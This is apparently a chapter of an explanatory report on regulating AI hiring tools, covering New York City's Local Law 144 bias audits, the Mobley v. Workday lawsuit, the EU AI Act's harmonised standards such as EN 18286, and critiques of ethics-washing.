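The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the rules and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor examine it every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

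The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so Hispanic women, for example, have their own ratio. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all the published audits they could find. Every ratio below 0.8 came from a comparison by race or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

Under this law, a fairness principle becomes a public table of numbers, which is more than most companies' principles require. But the city borrowed only part of the older procedure. It set no minimum ratio, and employers don't have to fix or stop using a tool that does badly. A company whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.4 for Black applicants meets its audit duty by publishing that number, although it may still be breaking other discrimination laws. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and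 Back* that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### What the ratio leaves out

Many tools score each applicant and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. In this invented example, the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers.

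| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Scored above the median | 510 | 490 | 0.96 |
| Scored in the top 100 | 70 | 30 | 0.43 |

The audit would report 0.96, although women are less than half as likely as men to get an interview.

Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The city allowed this because ratios based on very few people are unreliable. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) found that published audits had omitted 20% of their ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. An employer that attracts few Native American applicants therefore does not have to report how its software treats them.

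Other applicants are missing because they didn't state their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues found such gaps in 83% of audits and calculated how much they could affect the ratios. Suppose a tool passes 55 of 100 applicants known to be Black and 60% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.92. If another 50 applicants gave no race and all of them were Black, the tool could have passed anywhere from 55 to 105 of 150 Black applicants, and the true ratio could lie between 0.61 and 1.17. On this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the published ratios could fall below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

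The law omits age and disability. It takes its categories from the form employers use to report the race and sex of their staff to the EEOC. Age would be easy to add if employers collected it. Disability fits the method badly, because a timed video interview may screen out a deaf applicant and one who stammers for different reasons, and a single ratio for "disabled people" could hide both problems.

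The audit also doesn't check whether the tool measures anything relevant to the job. A tool that doesn't could still pass every comparison between groups. Software that picked applicants at random, for example, would have a ratio close to 1 for every large group. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions a reporter who scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English in an AI interview after answering entirely in German.

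The ratio counts only people who applied. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues showed in 2019 that Facebook delivered their adverts for lumber jobs to an audience that was about 90% male, although they hadn't targeted men. An employer that advertises this way could select the few women who apply at the same rate as the men and publish a perfect ratio.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

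Wright and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses.

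The study can't show that these figures reflect widespread disobedience, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore buy the same CV-scoring software and have different duties. A company that interviews whoever scores highest needs an audit, while one that tells its recruiters to treat the score as one factor among several doesn't. Applicants have no formal way to challenge a company's view of its own duties.

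An employer may have no published audit because it doesn't use such a tool, has decided that its tool isn't covered, is still looking for an auditor, put the report on a page that the students missed, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many don't. They emailed the employers to check their findings, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

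Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. Breaking the city's law for a year would cost at most $547,500 if the maximum penalty applied once a day, though the law doesn't make clear how to count violations. A federal discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help the plaintiff. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports the students found were below 0.8. Before the study began, one employer had taken down a report that showed low ratios for two groups, and it did not answer when the researchers asked about the report.

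Later evidence is less one-sided. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits, published in 44 reports up to November 2024, and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count because each audit contains many ratios, but it shows that many companies published an unflattering figure. The collection covers only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, while an industry report found that over 98% of them use software to track applicants.

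Some of the published figures also have little to do with the employer that posted them. The rules let employers pool their data, and Gerchick and colleagues think that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably share some results. Auditors may use test data when there isn't enough real data, and they did so in 16% of the reports. At least one auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stricter rules, but the team has published its dataset so that others can check it.

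### The auditors' view

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 auditors and other experts, held between July 2023 and January 2024. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition of the tools it covers. The public comments on the draft rules support this. Civil society groups often asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" condition, but industry wanted to keep it, and the city did.

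Auditors then struggled to get data. The law puts its duties on employers, but vendors usually hold the records, and some cited confidentiality agreements. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor, and said an unscrupulous auditor could easily choose rows of data that would give "stellar results". Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules forbid. One client had no data on gender, so it assumed that half its applicants were women because about half of Americans are.

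People who sell audits have also criticised the method. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose company sells software that automates these audits, discuss problems with impact ratios, demographic coverage and data reliability. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes that auditors of these tools check more than the calculation, including how a company governs the risk of bias.

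Still, most of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed supported the aim of the law. One compared it to a first pancake, which always turns out badly but has to be made. Several said it gave them a way into companies that had never discussed responsible AI. Preparing for an audit forced some clients to write down for the first time what their system did, and one auditor said this helped ordinary staff understand that they could have a say in how the company used AI. The IAPP's *Practical considerations for bias audits under NYC Local Law 144*, written for privacy professionals, also treats the audit as difficult and controversial but worth attempting.

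This is a reasonable defence of the law as a way to train companies, but much of the benefit came from consulting that the law doesn't require. Two interviewees said consulting paid better than auditing. An auditor who hopes to sell a client more services has a reason not to upset it.

The strongest argument for the tools is that no law requires employers to publish the same figures for human recruiters. An applicant who avoids a tool with a ratio of 0.85 may end up with a recruiter whose ratio would be 0.7. Wright and colleagues accept this point and suggest that employers also report on the human alternative.

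Vendors' claims about their own audits are less well supported. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but according to Gerchick and colleagues, the published version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

### Enforcement by the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. It concluded that the system was "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

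The department's own checks were also weak. It found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases in the same group, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Those cases remain potential because the definition of a covered tool is as hard for an inspector to apply as it was for the students. In a newsletter reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller's office acknowledges that violations are hard to identify when employers neither disclose their use of AI nor post an audit. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about software they don't know about.

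The department agreed to adopt most of the report's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI carries out the bias audits that the law requires, so stricter enforcement would bring it business, but other sources also suggest the department is becoming more active. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026) describes the city as developing a more concrete strategy for AI at work. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Commissioner Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, has more money and staff and is enforcing more aggressively across the department's work.

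More inspectors could find employers that rely on a tool and have published nothing, but they could do much less about an employer that truthfully says its recruiters weigh the score equally with other factors.

### Mobley v. Workday

The older way to challenge a hiring test is to sue. In 2023 a tutoring company, iTutorGroup, paid $365,000 to settle the EEOC's claim that its software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An applicant noticed the problem by applying twice with different dates of birth. Most software doesn't have such an obvious rule, so a case against Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use, is a more important test.

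Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and every employer rejected him. Workday first argued that it isn't an employer. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court agreed Workday wasn't an employment agency either, since it didn't recruit candidates, but held that it could plausibly be the employers' agent if they had handed over their usual job of rejecting and advancing applicants. Unlike Local Law 144, anti-discrimination law can therefore apply to a vendor.

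On 16 May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. Mobley only had to meet a low bar at that stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). According to Workday's filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its system in the relevant period (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025), a figure that includes rejections by people.

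In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, a position two federal appeals courts had taken (HR Dive). The age claim survived. *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June the judge also refused to dismiss further claims, including ones about disability and California employment law. Neither decision settled whether the software discriminates.

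On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises its arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features, and there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. Applicants described the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

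The last argument is serious because it suggests that some plaintiffs would have had the same experience without the AI. But it rests on applicants' own accounts, and a comparison of actual rejection rates by age would be much better evidence. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert couldn't analyse age because the data didn't include it. A city audit wouldn't have supplied those rates either, because Local Law 144 doesn't cover age.

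### Which routine has changed practice

The audit law has changed how some employers hire. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City because of the law, though it still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that other employers had also avoided the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. These decisions meet the test of substance because employers gave up the tools in response to the law. Nobody knows whether applicants benefited, since the recruiters who replaced the software may be more or less biased than it was. The law's effect on auditing may be fading. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year for a tool still in use.

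The threat of lawsuits has probably had more influence on the software. Nine of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed described 0.8 as a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy clients. The city's law doesn't mention 0.8, so the target comes from employers' fear of discrimination claims. The interviews are evidence of what clients ask for, but they don't show that the tools became fairer. The Workday case has not yet produced a documented change to the company's products, and after more than three years no court has ruled on whether they discriminate.

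The threat of lawsuits also undermines the audit by discouraging employers from publishing bad results. Lawmakers could protect employers that publish an audit from liability for what it reveals. Employers would probably then publish more audits, but courts might accept a table of ratios as proof of fair hiring, as legal endogeneity would predict. Wright and colleagues would rather extend the law to any tool that reduces applicants to a score or ranking, whatever weight the employer says it gives the result, and put all the audits in one public repository. They also suggest that a future law could set a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one.

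The threat of federal enforcement has weakened since these studies. After President Trump's 2025 order against disparate impact, the EEOC decided to close complaints that rested on that doctrine alone. Applicants can still sue under the Civil Rights Act, but they have to find the evidence themselves. In Illinois, the Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since 1 January 2026 and required employers to notify people when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An Illinois employer that sends every notice can therefore still break the law if its software produces discriminatory results.

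## The EU AI Act: ethics guidelines turned into product safety standards

The EU classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk AI. From December 2027, companies will have to show that such software meets the requirements of the AI Act before selling it in the EU, much as toy makers have to under toy safety law. The Act takes this method from product safety law and many of its values from voluntary ethics guidelines from 2019. Standards bodies, whose committees include many of the companies concerned, are now turning the requirements into procedures.

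### From seven requirements to legal duties

In 2018 the European Commission appointed a group of 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society. Their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) set out seven requirements for all AI systems, each with several parts. The group later added a self-assessment checklist for organisations, but nobody enforced any of it.

McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, see the AI Act's protection of fundamental rights as a way to move many of these concerns into enforceable law. The Act does this mainly for high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, education, credit assessment or law enforcement. Others are part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, as many medical devices do. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that sells the system under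 its own name after developing it or having it developed. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

| Requirement in 2019 | Duty on providers of high-risk systems | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Oversight kept, agency narrowed |
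| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15: manage risks throughout the system's life; ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Kept, with required tests added |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: use relevant and sufficiently representative data, as free of errors as possible | Data governance kept, privacy left to the GDPR |
| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13: write technical documentation, keep automatic logs, give users instructions | Traceability kept, explanation narrowed |
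| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: look for biases in the data and correct them | Narrowed, with consultation dropped |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Dropped |
| Accountability | Article 17: run a quality management system with named responsibilities | Kept, with inspections and fines added, but redress narrowed |

The Act preserved robustness and safety best, since product safety law has always dealt with them. The provider of a recruitment tool must test the tool against metrics chosen in advance, state its accuracy in the instructions, and keep managing its risks after the sale.

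Human agency and transparency changed more, because the duties now focus on the people who use an AI system rather than those it affects. The 2019 experts wanted people to understand AI systems well enough to make their own decisions about them. Article 14 concerns the staff who oversee the system. A recruiter must be able to overrule a score and should know how easy it is to trust one too much, but this doesn't help an applicant who would rather not be scored. Article 13 requires the provider to inform the deployer, the organisation using the system, which here is the employer. Applicants have to rely on Article 86, which gives people less than the guidelines asked for but does give them a legal right to ask a deployer to explain the role that a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them.

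The Act turns the guidelines' fairness principle mostly into requirements for data. Providers must examine their datasets for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, but the Act sets no limit on how much a system's results may differ between groups. It does make EU accessibility rules for disabled people binding. The guidelines also encouraged organisations to consult affected people throughout a system's life, which the Act leaves voluntary.

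Accountability gained the most from the Act. If a recruitment tool breaches EU discrimination law, the breach may count as a "serious incident" that the provider has to report to the authorities. New York's audit law has no equivalent duty. The Act does less for redress. Anyone can complain to the authority that supervises the product, but the Act gives them no right to compensation, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew its separate proposal on liability for AI.

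In 2023 the European Parliament also wanted every AI system to follow general principles similar to the experts' seven, but the final Act mentions the seven only in its non-binding preamble. Article 9 limits risk management to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or better information. A company can therefore assess every risk that Article 9 covers without asking whether employers should use software to rank people at all.

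### Well-being and the voluntary codes

The guidelines' sixth requirement asked organisations to consider a system's energy use, its effects on people's social lives and skills, and its influence on democracy. In 2023 Parliament tried to keep part of this by proposing that high-risk systems be required to record their energy consumption. The final Act instead asks the authorities to encourage voluntary codes of conduct, in which companies may commit to reducing environmental impact, involving people from different backgrounds in design, and protecting vulnerable groups.

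Other parts of the Act turn a few of the guidelines' concerns into binding rules. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must generally document a model's known or estimated energy use. The Act also bans some socially harmful practices, including social scoring, and classes AI meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, but it sets no similar duty for effects on jobs.

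This outcome is unsurprising, since few of the principles that Jobin and colleagues collected covered sustainability. But industry professionals told McCormack and colleagues that they worried about high energy consumption, political radicalisation, loss of culture and growing social inequality, among other things. A provider can ignore most of these concerns while meeting every duty in the table.

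### How a harmonised standard gets its legal force

The Act's duties are general. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. EU product law usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out that this reliance on standards sets the AI Act apart from earlier European digital laws such as the GDPR.

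Three organisations can write these standards: CEN (most industries), CENELEC (electrical engineering) and ETSI (telecommunications). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, send experts to it. In the newsletter article *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith says the committee has 17 partner and liaison organisations, including trade unions, consumer groups and equality bodies.

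The committee drafts a text, and the national bodies collect comments and vote. If they approve the final version, the Commission decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Once the standard is cited, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers, which are listed in an annex.

*The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, explains that the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof in the provider's favour, though authorities can still ask questions and rebut it. Standards remain voluntary, but a company that complies another way has to justify its choice. The Commission can also write binding "common specifications" if the standards are missing or inadequate.

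Following standards can also reduce outside scrutiny. Most providers of high-risk systems outside regulated products, including providers of recruitment tools, will assess their own compliance. Providers of certain biometric systems may do the same if they have applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, they need an assessment by a notified body, the kind of private assessor that checks medical devices.

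### A recruitment tool under the quality management standard

The first of these standards is EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), went out for public comment in October 2025. In ordinary quality management, quality partly means satisfying customers. The draft defines it as a "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements", including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. This matters for a recruitment tool because the customer is the employer, while most of the risk falls on applicants.

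Suppose a company sells software that ranks CVs. Under the draft, the company first lists all the legal requirements that apply to the tool and writes a strategy for meeting them. Senior management adopts a quality policy and makes named people responsible.

The company then turns each legal duty into a requirement that someone can verify. Article 14's duty on human oversight might become "a recruiter can restore any rejected applicant in two clicks, and the screen shows the reasons for the score". Testers write down the test conditions and pass criteria, and the company finishes the tests before selling the tool. The draft requires acceptance criteria, but the company chooses them. If it accepts a gap of five percentage points between men and women, an auditor can check whether the tool stays within that gap much more easily than whether the gap is fair.

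The company also has to document how it collects, labels and deletes data, and to evaluate its suppliers, on site where necessary. This would have helped AstraZeneca, which couldn't find out how an outside partner had trained one of its systems. The company must also control changes to its system. If its software keeps learning, it can plan and validate some changes in advance, as medical device makers can in the United States.

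After the sale, the company tracks the tool's performance, complaints and new risks. According to CMS, it must report serious incidents within two days if they involve critical infrastructure, ten days if they involve a death and fifteen days otherwise. It can send a provisional report first. Each step produces records for auditors and authorities.

Some 2019 concerns that the law had left voluntary reappear in the draft. Annex A describes how to consult affected people about their rights, from the first idea to final testing, but it is guidance, so a company can follow the standard without doing it. Clause 8.6 covers identifying and reducing environmental impacts, but CMS's table linking the draft to Article 17 matches it to no legal duty, so an authority would have little basis for enforcing it. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), the British standards body's description of the published version,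 still includes environmental sustainability. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18287 AI Requirements and guidance for the environmental impact evaluation* shows that the committee also has a separate draft on measuring the environmental impact of AI.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Many companies already hold, or are considering, a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI in any organisation. Under the standard, a company sets policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and keeps improving its procedures. It also chooses controls from a list and justifies any it leaves out.

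ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 overlap, but an auditor examines different things under each. ISO/IEC 42001 concerns whether an organisation governs AI responsibly, while EN 18286 concerns whether its procedures keep each AI system in line with the Act, according to *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, a presentation by BSI staff (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026).

| What Article 17 requires | ISO/IEC 42001 | Draft EN 18286 |
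|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | Not covered | Written strategy |
| Testing of each system | General process requirements and selectable controls | Tests with acceptance criteria, completed before sale |
| Data management | Selectable controls | Required procedures from collection to disposal |
| Monitoring after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | Monitoring of each system's risks |
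| Reporting serious incidents | Not covered | Legal deadlines and investigation records |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore shows that an auditor found a working management system in the part of the organisation it covers. It doesn't show that any product is accurate or fair, or complies with the AI Act. A company could hold one while selling a recruitment tool that ranks women lower, if it follows its procedures for assessing and handling such risks. The certificate also gives no presumption of conformity. It is still useful preparation, since Naderi and colleagues estimate that the management parts of the two standards overlap heavily.

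A certificate under EN 18286 covers procedures and doesn't approve the product. Naderi and colleagues also warn that if a company with no high-risk systems obtains one, the "quality" it certifies means little, because few legal requirements apply to that company. This is candid advice from an organisation that sells certification. But they also state in the same presentation that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment, which is wrong for most recruitment tools and could persuade companies to buy an assessment they don't need.

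### Fundamental rights as acceptable risks

Product safety law works well when people broadly agree about the harm. A lift shouldn't fall, for example, and engineers can measure how much load its cable bears. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the AI Act would leave value-laden choices about rights to standards bodies with little experience of them, and that these bodies would do much of the real rule-making. They also objected that the draft gave people harmed by AI no way to complain. The final version added rights to complain and to receive an explanation, but kept the role of standards.

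The difficulty is sharpest in Article 9, under which a provider reduces risks until it judges the remainder acceptable, as in the risk file for a medical device. Suppose the CV software rejects 2,000 women in a year, ten of them because they had taken maternity leave. The provider might rate the probability as low, at 0.5%, and the severity as moderate, because the women can apply elsewhere. The risk could then count as acceptable on a typical risk grid. But under EU equality law, treating even one woman worse because of maternity leave is sex discrimination, regardless of how the provider rates the risk.

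The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, covers fundamental rights alongside health and safety, explicitly considers vulnerable people, and contains methods for deciding whether a provider's measures achieve an acceptable level of risk. Including rights is an improvement on the device makers' ISO 14971, but the critics dispute whether acceptable risk is the right test for fundamental rights.

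One answer is that the AI Act doesn't replace equality law. The presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act, so the ten women could still sue the employer, and the provider's logs might give them evidence they would otherwise lack. This is a good answer for rights that people already enforce in court, but a weaker one for harms that nobody notices, because a provider that has recorded the risk as acceptable has no reason to tell the women about it.

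Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt examine the choices facing the standards bodies in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The bodies could settle hard questions themselves, such as which kind of fairness a hiring tool should aim for, but they have no democratic mandate to do so. They could look for existing consensus, as such bodies have usually done, but where there is none, the standard would stay vague, the developer would decide, and the public would gain a false sense of safety. Laux and colleagues prefer standards that require a minimum of testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people with the legitimacy to decide have the information they need.

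The draft quality standard comes close to that proposal on testing and documentation but falls short on public disclosure, because its records are for auditors and authorities. A hospital choosing a recruitment tool would get instructions for use, but a job applicant would not see the company's five-point limit or the reasons for it.

### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of JTC 21 for its report *Bias baked in* (2025). It found that 55% came from companies or consultancies and only a small minority from civil society. The group then complained about the Commission to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry into how transparent and inclusive the standard-setting process is.

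Counting committee members doesn't show who wrote which clause, and a committee needs people who build AI to write workable tests. But attending technical meetings for years costs money, and large companies can spare the staff. National standards bodies cast the votes, so trade unions and consumer groups can argue for changes but can't block the text. The draft made consultation with affected people optional, though it doesn't show whether industry members wanted that.

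Consumer representatives view the result more favourably. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, took part from the start and argued for clear requirements on consumer protection and accountability. The page presents the standard as a stronger safeguard against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI.

The AI Act's arrangement is an unusually open form of the legal endogeneity that Edelman described among American employers. Companies help to write the procedures, and the Commission then formally accepts them. The public can comment on a draft and the Commission can refuse to cite it, whereas a grievance procedure in a personnel handbook was subject to neither check. However, companies and campaigners usually have to buy the standards, which limits access. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about toy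 safety, that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law.

### Checkable and affordable duties

Supporters of standards reply that general duties are of little use if nobody can check them. An inspector can't test whether a company "respects fundamental rights", but can ask for the acceptance criteria, the date of the last validation and the name of the person who approved it. Standards also save companies from paying lawyers to interpret each article separately. The draft includes tables that match its clauses to ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, and to ISO/IEC 42001. CMS expects most organisations can adapt their existing systems.

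Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *Making digital regulation work*, call technical standards the cornerstone of compliance with the AI Act. They want standard-setting to be inclusive and warn that European companies could otherwise fall behind. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems and sits on the board of the German AI Association, and Ebel works at the same company, so both have a commercial interest in demand for AI testing. Their concern for small providers is still reasonable, because a start-up is less able than a large company to spend months working out what "appropriate" accuracy means.

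McCormack and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, most of them at technology companies that already relied on AI. Eleven complained that standards specific to trustworthy AI were lacking, and five were confused about what the AI Act would mean for them. Thirteen thought companies were rushing to introduce AI without properly considering the risks. Ten said they had to take other companies' compliance on blind faith, a problem that the supplier checks in EN 18286 address.

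The same interviews give reasons for caution. Three participants thought ISO standards were no longer enough and wanted real-time technical assessments of AI systems. Two wanted certificates to be based on quantified evidence, and two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve their clients. Six described a conflict between fairness and profit, which a documented procedure may record but not resolve. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks and included no machine learning engineers, so the counts are better evidence that these worries exist than of how common they are.

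The standards also add the most procedure in the areas that the start-up developers in Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos's study considered high effort and low impact. A standard could reduce the effort by specifying what developers should write, but it would change their view of the impact only if it helped them find faults they would otherwise miss.

Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, accept that companies need legal certainty in the long run, but argue that some uncertainty is useful because developers, auditors and authorities work out what a requirement means while trying to apply it. They recommend doing some of this work in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under an authority's supervision. Fixing the details too early could cut that learning short. This argument is more convincing for fairness measures, which experts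 still dispute, than for incident reporting, where a company mainly needs to know when and where to report.

### The delay until 2027 and 2028

Adam Leon Smith reports that the committee was supposed to finish the standards in August 2025, a year before most high-risk duties would start, but the date slipped into 2026. The delay gave companies a strong argument for postponing the law, since they would have had to comply without the standards meant to explain how.

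The EU delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in a July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The preamble cites late standards and slow preparations by national authorities as reasons why compliance was proving more burdensome than expected. According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, including medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

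The amendment also lightens some duties. All small and medium-sized companies can now use a simplified quality management system, which was originally available only to the smallest. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The definition of "safety component" no longer covers AI that only assists users or improves efficiency, so fewer products will count as high-risk.

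CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of the first standard in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October 2026. A recruitment tool maker that follows the standard is therefore presumed to conform with Article 17 more than a year before the duty applies.

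But a quality management system depends on other standards for its content. In July, Naderi and colleagues still listed the standards on risk management, data governance, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity as drafts, and CMS mentions another on bias. Until the Commission cites them, a provider can show that it has a recognised procedure for testing its software, but no recognised standard sets out what the tests should contain.

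Companies are also waiting for the Commission to explain how to combine their existing routines with the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists forthcoming guidelines on three provisions that deal with this, covering the high-risk requirements in general, risk management and quality management. The amendment also requires the Commission to request joint standards for companies that must meet both the AI Act and a product safety law. These guidelines and standards will determine how much a device maker must add to its existing risk file and quality manual.

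## The charge of ethics-washing and the replies

Critics often accuse a company of ethics-washing when it publishes AI principles and little seems to change. They mean that it uses ethical commitments to gain trust or avoid regulation without acting on them. The term comes from "greenwashing". According to Delacroix and Wagner's *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation* (2021), it appeared as early as 2016 in the Castlebridge report on technology ethics. Harcourt's *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026) compares the practice to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. In his account, a company appears to take an ethical worry seriously and then disposes of it with a "meaningless kitemark" (the Kitemark is a British quality label).

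Critics use "ethics-washing" for several different accusations. Some concern a company's motives, some the effect of its principles on legislation, and others a gap between its words and its conduct. Evidence for one accusation often does little to support the others.

### Ethics as an escape from regulation

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that ethics had become the new industry self-regulation. Policymakers who were unable or unwilling to legislate could present ethics as a concrete policy, and companies could talk about going beyond the law while ignoring it. He describes a conference panel where a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved. She took no responsibility for a scandal in which the health data of 1.6 million people had been transferred without a legal basis, and blamed the British government.

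Wagner also criticised the European Commission's plan to base AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why the Commission didn't simply call for companies to respect those rights in digital technology. Guidelines can't be enforced in court, and the Commission had threatened stricter rules without saying when it would introduce them. In his view, companies would have to violate the rights often and publicly before the Commission made those rights enforceable.

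He proposed six minimum conditions for taking an ethics programme seriously:

- It involves all relevant stakeholders early and regularly.
- It has independent oversight from outside.
- It explains openly why people took particular decisions.
- It keeps a stable list of values and can justify the selection.
- It doesn't substitute ethics for fundamental or human rights.
- It states how its commitments relate to the law, and what happens when the two conflict.

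These conditions are useful because an outsider can check most of them without knowing anyone's motives. AstraZeneca, for example, consulted outside academics and paid for an external audit, so it would do fairly well on the first two. It would do badly on explaining its decisions, because nobody outside the company knows what its board for high-risk uses decided.

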